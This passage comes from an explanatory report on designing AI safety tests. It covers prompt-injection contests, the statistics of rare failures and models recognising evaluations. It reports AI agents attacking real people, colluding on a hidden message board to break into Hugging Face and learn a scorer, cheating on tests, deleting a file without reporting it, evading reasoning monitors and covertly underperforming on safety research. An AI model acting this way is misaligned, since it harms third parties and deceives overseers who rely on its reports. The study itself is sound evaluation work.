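About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest, but the rate depends on what counts as an attempt. For the spring contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports an average of 12.7% based on user sessions. In the later contest, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

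Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to see whether attacks carried over between models. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An organiser could therefore build a small, difficult test from attacks on the strongest model, though only 44 of the attacks came from Opus. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had beaten, so a single trial is unreliable.

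These contests produce test items cheaply. The late 2025 prizes come to about $5 per successful attack, or $15 for each one selected for the rerun, not counting staff and computing. But the attacks are far from independent. One person, for example, submitted 63 nearly identical attacks.

Gray Swan has continued the contest. Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and current models for each round, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. This is the closest existing example of a safety competition with a new test every round. Attackers' success rates still can't be compared directly between rounds, because the attackers also improve. Even within the spring contest, the measured rate against OpenAI's o3 may have been higher because o3 joined late, after attackers had practised on other models.

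AI companies sponsor these contests, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design the scenarios for the late 2025 contest. Anthropic had proposed that contest, and its models did best. Hiding the models' names made it harder for attackers to favour one company, but a company could still have prepared its model for scenarios it had helped to write.

### Retired items that are too dangerous to publish

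After the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan published its test software but only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on an open Qwen model but not on any of the closed models. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while the British and American government institutes received everything. Gray Swan turned 4,700 attacks from the spring contest into a benchmark that it planned to keep private.

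Most outsiders can't check the scoring of the late 2025 contest because the organisers didn't publish all the transcripts. A language model usually judged whether the agent's final answer hid the attack from the user, and gave it a mark out of ten. The organisers set the pass mark at seven based on their experience with earlier contests, and didn't test it on the new data. With all the transcripts, anyone could have checked whether a different pass mark changed the results.

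Cruz and Aji's suggestion of delaying publication may not be enough. The attacks from late 2025 worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the contest. Attacks can therefore stay dangerous after companies withdraw the models they were written for.

If MLCommons split AILuminate's original prompts at random into a public practice half and a hidden test half, the share of faulty prompts in the public half is a good estimate of the share in the hidden half. The estimate won't cover prompts that MLCommons later adds only to the hidden test.

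Gray Swan gives companies the attacks to help them make their models more robust. As with AVERI's report to Google, sharing them makes a second test on the same items less informative, so the contest always needs new attacks.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

A few hundred items are often enough to rank models that solve about half of them, but far too few to show that a serious failure is rare.

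Suppose a model fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 trials, the exact answer is 0.99%, so a model that passes all 300 could still fail about once in every 100 cases.

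The last column below uses the lowest of the earlier illustrative costs, which comes to $2,500 per usable item.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Cost of new items each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $750,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $7.5 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $75 million |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. Similar items raise it too. If 300 items are worth only 55 independent ones, as in the earlier example, a perfect result leaves a failure rate of about 5% possible. The limit applies only to cases like those in the test, and only if the model didn't behave better because it recognised the test.

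AILuminate has enough prompts to put a strict upper bound on the overall violation rate, but not on the rate for each hazard. If a system commits no violations in 12,000 independent prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.025%. If the prompts are spread evenly, each hazard has 1,000, and a perfect result gives an upper bound of 0.3%, three times the maximum for "Excellent".

Marking errors matter more when failures are rare. If the evaluator wrongly marks one safe response in 500 as a violation, a perfectly safe system appears to fail 0.2% of the time and misses the top grade. MLCommons cites an estimate that disagreement between evaluators over particular items accounts for 44% to 61% of the variance in safety measurements. MLCommons plans to send the cases that are hardest for the evaluator to mark to human reviewers.

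### Why the best model may not be safe enough

Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the late 2025 contest, but attacks on it still succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, which may be too high. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 140 and a 95% chance after 600, and software can make that many attempts quickly.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent is allowed to do and what other protections surround it, so the contest results are not enough to judge it. The organisers had asked companies to switch off their usual filters, and attackers could see more of the agent's conversation than they normally would. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use.

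The contest also supports Hardt's view that rankings carry over better than absolute numbers. When the organisers reran the selected attacks, success rates rose about fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus and from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Opus was still the most robust model and Gemini was still among the weaker ones.

AILuminate's middle grades have a similar limitation, because a system can do better than the reference models and still be too dangerous for a particular use. TrojAI's AUC measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, but a buyer has to decide whether to reject a given model. A detector might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. Nine out of ten of its alarms would be correct in a TrojAI test where half the models have backdoors, but fewer than one in 100 would be correct if only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor.

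A regulator that wants to use a competition to approve models would have to set an acceptable failure rate for each use before the round, then pay for enough test items to check whether models meet it. TrojAI set a target score for its early rounds, but the target measured how well detectors predicted the answers, not how much harm their mistakes would cause.

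## When the model can recognise the test or look for the answers

Even thousands of test items can't show how often a model fails in real use if it behaves differently during a test. A model can often recognise a test even when the items are secret. The task may be unusually tidy, the company in it may be invented, and the file the model isn't supposed to open may be in the first folder it looks in. An agent can also examine the machine it runs on and detect the test harness.

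| Failure | Effect on the result | What new sealed items do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the answers beforehand | Score too high | Prevent it, unless the items leak |
| The model recognises the test and changes its behaviour | Conduct usually looks too good, occasionally too bad | Little, if the format stays the same |
| The model searches for answers or grading information during the run | Score too high | Leave no published answers to find, but don't protect the scorer |
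| The model deliberately does worse | Score too low | Nothing |

These failures can occur together. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a March 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a public test of web research. The model suspected that it was being tested, worked out which test it was, and decrypted the published answers. A new, sealed test would have had no answers online to decrypt, but the model could still have suspected that it was being tested.

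### Measuring test recognition and its effect

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the two apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models and people both did better on agent transcripts than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for safety testing because agents can do the most damage.

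A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. Comparing runs where a model mentions being tested with runs where it doesn't can't show whether awareness changes its behaviour, because the most artificial scenarios may also be the easiest to handle well. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found causal evidence that awareness of being tested makes covert actions less common, so part of that improvement may not carry over to real use.

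Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, but in only 0.5% when it does. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios, its measured failure rate is 1.4%, less than a third of the 5% rate in real use. Using ten times as many items would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be around 1.4%. Making the scenarios realistic enough to halve the recognition rate would raise the measured failure rate to 3.2%.

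Test recognition is harder to rule out with newer models. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. The new model's system card, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month, also reports more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model may really behave better, but these results alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from recognising the test.

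### What the UK institute found when it replayed an incident

The UK AI Security Institute unexpectedly encountered the same problem in July 2026, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access on. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's finding that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

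The institute later replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately. If the model believed this statement about the target, it can't have attacked only because it thought the target was fake. But a model that already suspects a test may treat such a statement as part of the test.

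Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, and more often said they were being tested. They may have better judgement, or they may have recognised a kind of scenario that had become well known. An organiser could try to separate the two explanations by removing the cues that reveal the test while keeping the harmful option the same. If attacks then became more common, recognition would explain at least part of the improvement.

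Believing that a task is a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic examined four earlier incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model might reasonably do things in a simulation that it would refuse to do to a real company. A bad result in such a test could therefore overstate the danger in ordinary use, though the harm is real if the simulation is connected to the internet.

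### New items in an old format

If every round describes a new fictional company with a new incriminating email, a model can recognise the pattern without having seen any of the items. Replacing items stops a model from remembering a particular scenario, but models could get better at recognising the format over time, because the organiser publishes each old round and developers may train on it.

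Before the submission freeze, an organiser can measure how easily models recognise the test by mixing the new scenarios with records of real work, as Needham and colleagues did, and having offline models try to pick out the tests. An AUC near 0.5 would mean those models can't tell the two apart. The organiser could then rewrite the scenarios that are easiest to spot, and compare the AUC between rounds to see whether the tests become easier to recognise as their format grows familiar. Stronger hosted models may still detect cues that the offline ones miss.

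Some evidence suggests that realistic scenarios are possible. Nexairi Mentis, a secondary source, describes a study in which the UK institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The models couldn't reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment, and the institute found no confirmed sabotage. However, two Claude models often refused the research tasks, and a refusal doesn't show how a model would behave if it accepted the work.

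Varying the format also helps. If some scenarios are long coding jobs, others are office chores and others are chats that go wrong only after an hour, one learned cue won't give away the whole test. But the variety makes results harder to compare between rounds. Realism also conflicts with containment. A live internet connection makes a task more convincing, but the July tests show the risk of giving an agent one.

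### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In a separate incident that month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, although The Decoder had initially reported that it was to steal solutions. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

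In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the Redwood Research scientist Greenblatt (2026) summarises the reasons the agents gave for the attack. The most common was to learn enough about the scorer to trick or tamper with it, though some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks. The investigators mostly had data from one week, and their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so they could not say how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

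The scoring code, grading instructions and logs of a sealed test therefore need as much protection as its answers. It is safest to keep them all on machines that the agents' machines can't reach, and to copy each agent's work there for scoring only after its run has ended. An agent that escapes its own machine then won't find them. The organiser should also keep the sealed files off shared platforms that agents may need for ordinary work.

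The incident also raises a problem for Cruz and Aji's plan to publish the scoring code after each round. According to Greenblatt, the agents had read a published paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail them if they cheated openly, so they worked hard to make their cheats look legitimate. If an organiser publishes its scoring code and reuses it, the next round's agents can study it for weaknesses, even if the test items are new. The organiser can still publish the old code so that others can check it, but it should change the checks that an agent could exploit and have people read a sample of the successful runs.

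Impossible items make cheating more likely. The agent that started the message board had concluded that its task had no legitimate solution. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* similarly finds that models which almost never cheat on standard tasks cheat more on harder versions. Having experts confirm that every item can be solved therefore makes a test safer as well as fairer.

### Why runs have to stay separate

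*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads, using 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In one experiment, the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when no teammate had submitted anything, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

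The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen a shared record containing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Replacing the test items between two stages of a competition therefore wouldn't help if agents kept their memories from the first stage.

If agents can see each other's work, their runs are also no longer independent trials. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One early cheat could change the results of dozens of runs, so the usual formulas for standard errors would make the average look far more precise than it is. An organiser has to start every run with an empty memory and nothing shared. Some agents would still cheat, as the 33% shows, but their cheating wouldn't affect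 other agents' scores.

### How often agents cheat

In July, the UK AI Security Institute published cheating rates from its cybersecurity tests. The institute counts actions as cheating if they go outside the task's scope or break an explicit rule. An automated monitor read each run and may have missed some cases, so the institute treats the rates as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder reports that the models searched online for solutions, attacked systems outside the target and probed the evaluation software.

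*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security firm Dreadnode, found that 37.1% of passes by 22 models involved cheating. This percentage can't be compared directly with the institute's much lower figures, which have a different denominator. The models passed in 41.5% of runs and solved the task honestly in 26.1%, so about 15% of all runs ended in a dishonest pass.

Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. Under the strictest instructions, the overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still produced dishonest passes. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. New sealed items would probably cause a similar shift, because they leave no published solutions to find but don't protect the machines. Better protection of the test environment can be more effective. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple protective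 changes cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

### Gray Swan's cheating tracker

Those studies mostly concern hacking tasks, where the model is asked to break into something. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Its score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes cheating in this test as taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. This includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without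 reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, gives the same lowest and highest rates. Small differences near the top mean little, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide very different behaviour. An agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does one that cheats in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. The difference would matter to a company buying an agent for work that resembles the one bad scenario.

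The gap between 4% and 50% is far too large to be chance. Test recognition could explain part of it, if the models with low cheating rates are also the ones that recognise tests most often. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, and its system card reports increased signs of test recognition. Publishing how often each model mentioned being tested, alongside how often it cheated, would help readers judge this.

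Gray Swan keeps the tracker's scenarios private but reuses them for each new release, so a developer may have logged them, as with any reused hidden test. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### When a model deliberately does worse

Every failure so far tends to make a model look better than it is, except when it mistakes real targets for simulated ones, but a model can also make itself look less capable. OpenAI's safety overview for the release of GPT-6 Astra warned that the model could evade monitoring of its written reasoning under adversarial conditions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that in some of those tests the model escaped detection by deliberately underperforming. Researchers had pushed it to evade its monitors, so these tests showed mainly that it could underperform on purpose. OpenAI also found it less likely overall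 than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, is more worrying because nobody had asked the model to do worse. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then tested it on matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

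The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. For many of these tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors, OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. Instead, the model accepted the work and did it badly without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

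Keeping the test secret doesn't stop a model from holding back, because it can answer badly without having seen the items beforehand. An organiser can copy OpenAI's method and write some items in two versions that differ only in their stated purpose. The test would have to be fairly large, because with independent items, each version needs about 250 items for a gap between 10% and 16% to be twice its standard error. Comparing the versions also can't detect a model that holds back equally on both.

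### Which safety claims a fresh test can support

New items are still useful because they rule out memory as an explanation for a good score, which can make a large difference in capability tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post about OpenAI's published results, reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of software exploits but 39% on one rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The rebuilt test may simply be harder, so the drop doesn't measure contamination. But the 39% is better evidence than the 100% that the model can attack software with unpublished flaws.

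A success is especially convincing when the organiser hasn't planted anything to find. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test that gives the model a verifiable goal without a planted flaw or a prepared route to it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Recognising a test doesn't give a model the skill to solve it, so it can't explain those successes, provided the model didn't tamper with the check.

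A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. If a model scores 5% on new items about dangerous biology, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have refused, deliberately underperformed or run out of computing time. Claiming that a model can't do something dangerous therefore requires evidence that the testers got its best performance, for example by training it further on similar tasks or giving it a larger budget. Prize contests can mostly ignore this problem because their entrants want to win, but in a safety test both the model and its developer may benefit from a low score.

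Claims about a model's everyday conduct are even harder to support. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is good evidence that the two models behave differently in that kind of test, but much weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra will stay within its limits at work. It may have recognised the test, and a model with a failure rate of about 1% could still pass a few hundred cases without a failure.

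Evidence about how models behave therefore has to come partly from real use. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. Organisers could turn those records into more realistic scenarios for the next round, though they couldn't fairly test a company on a scenario based on a record it had supplied, because the company would already have seen it.
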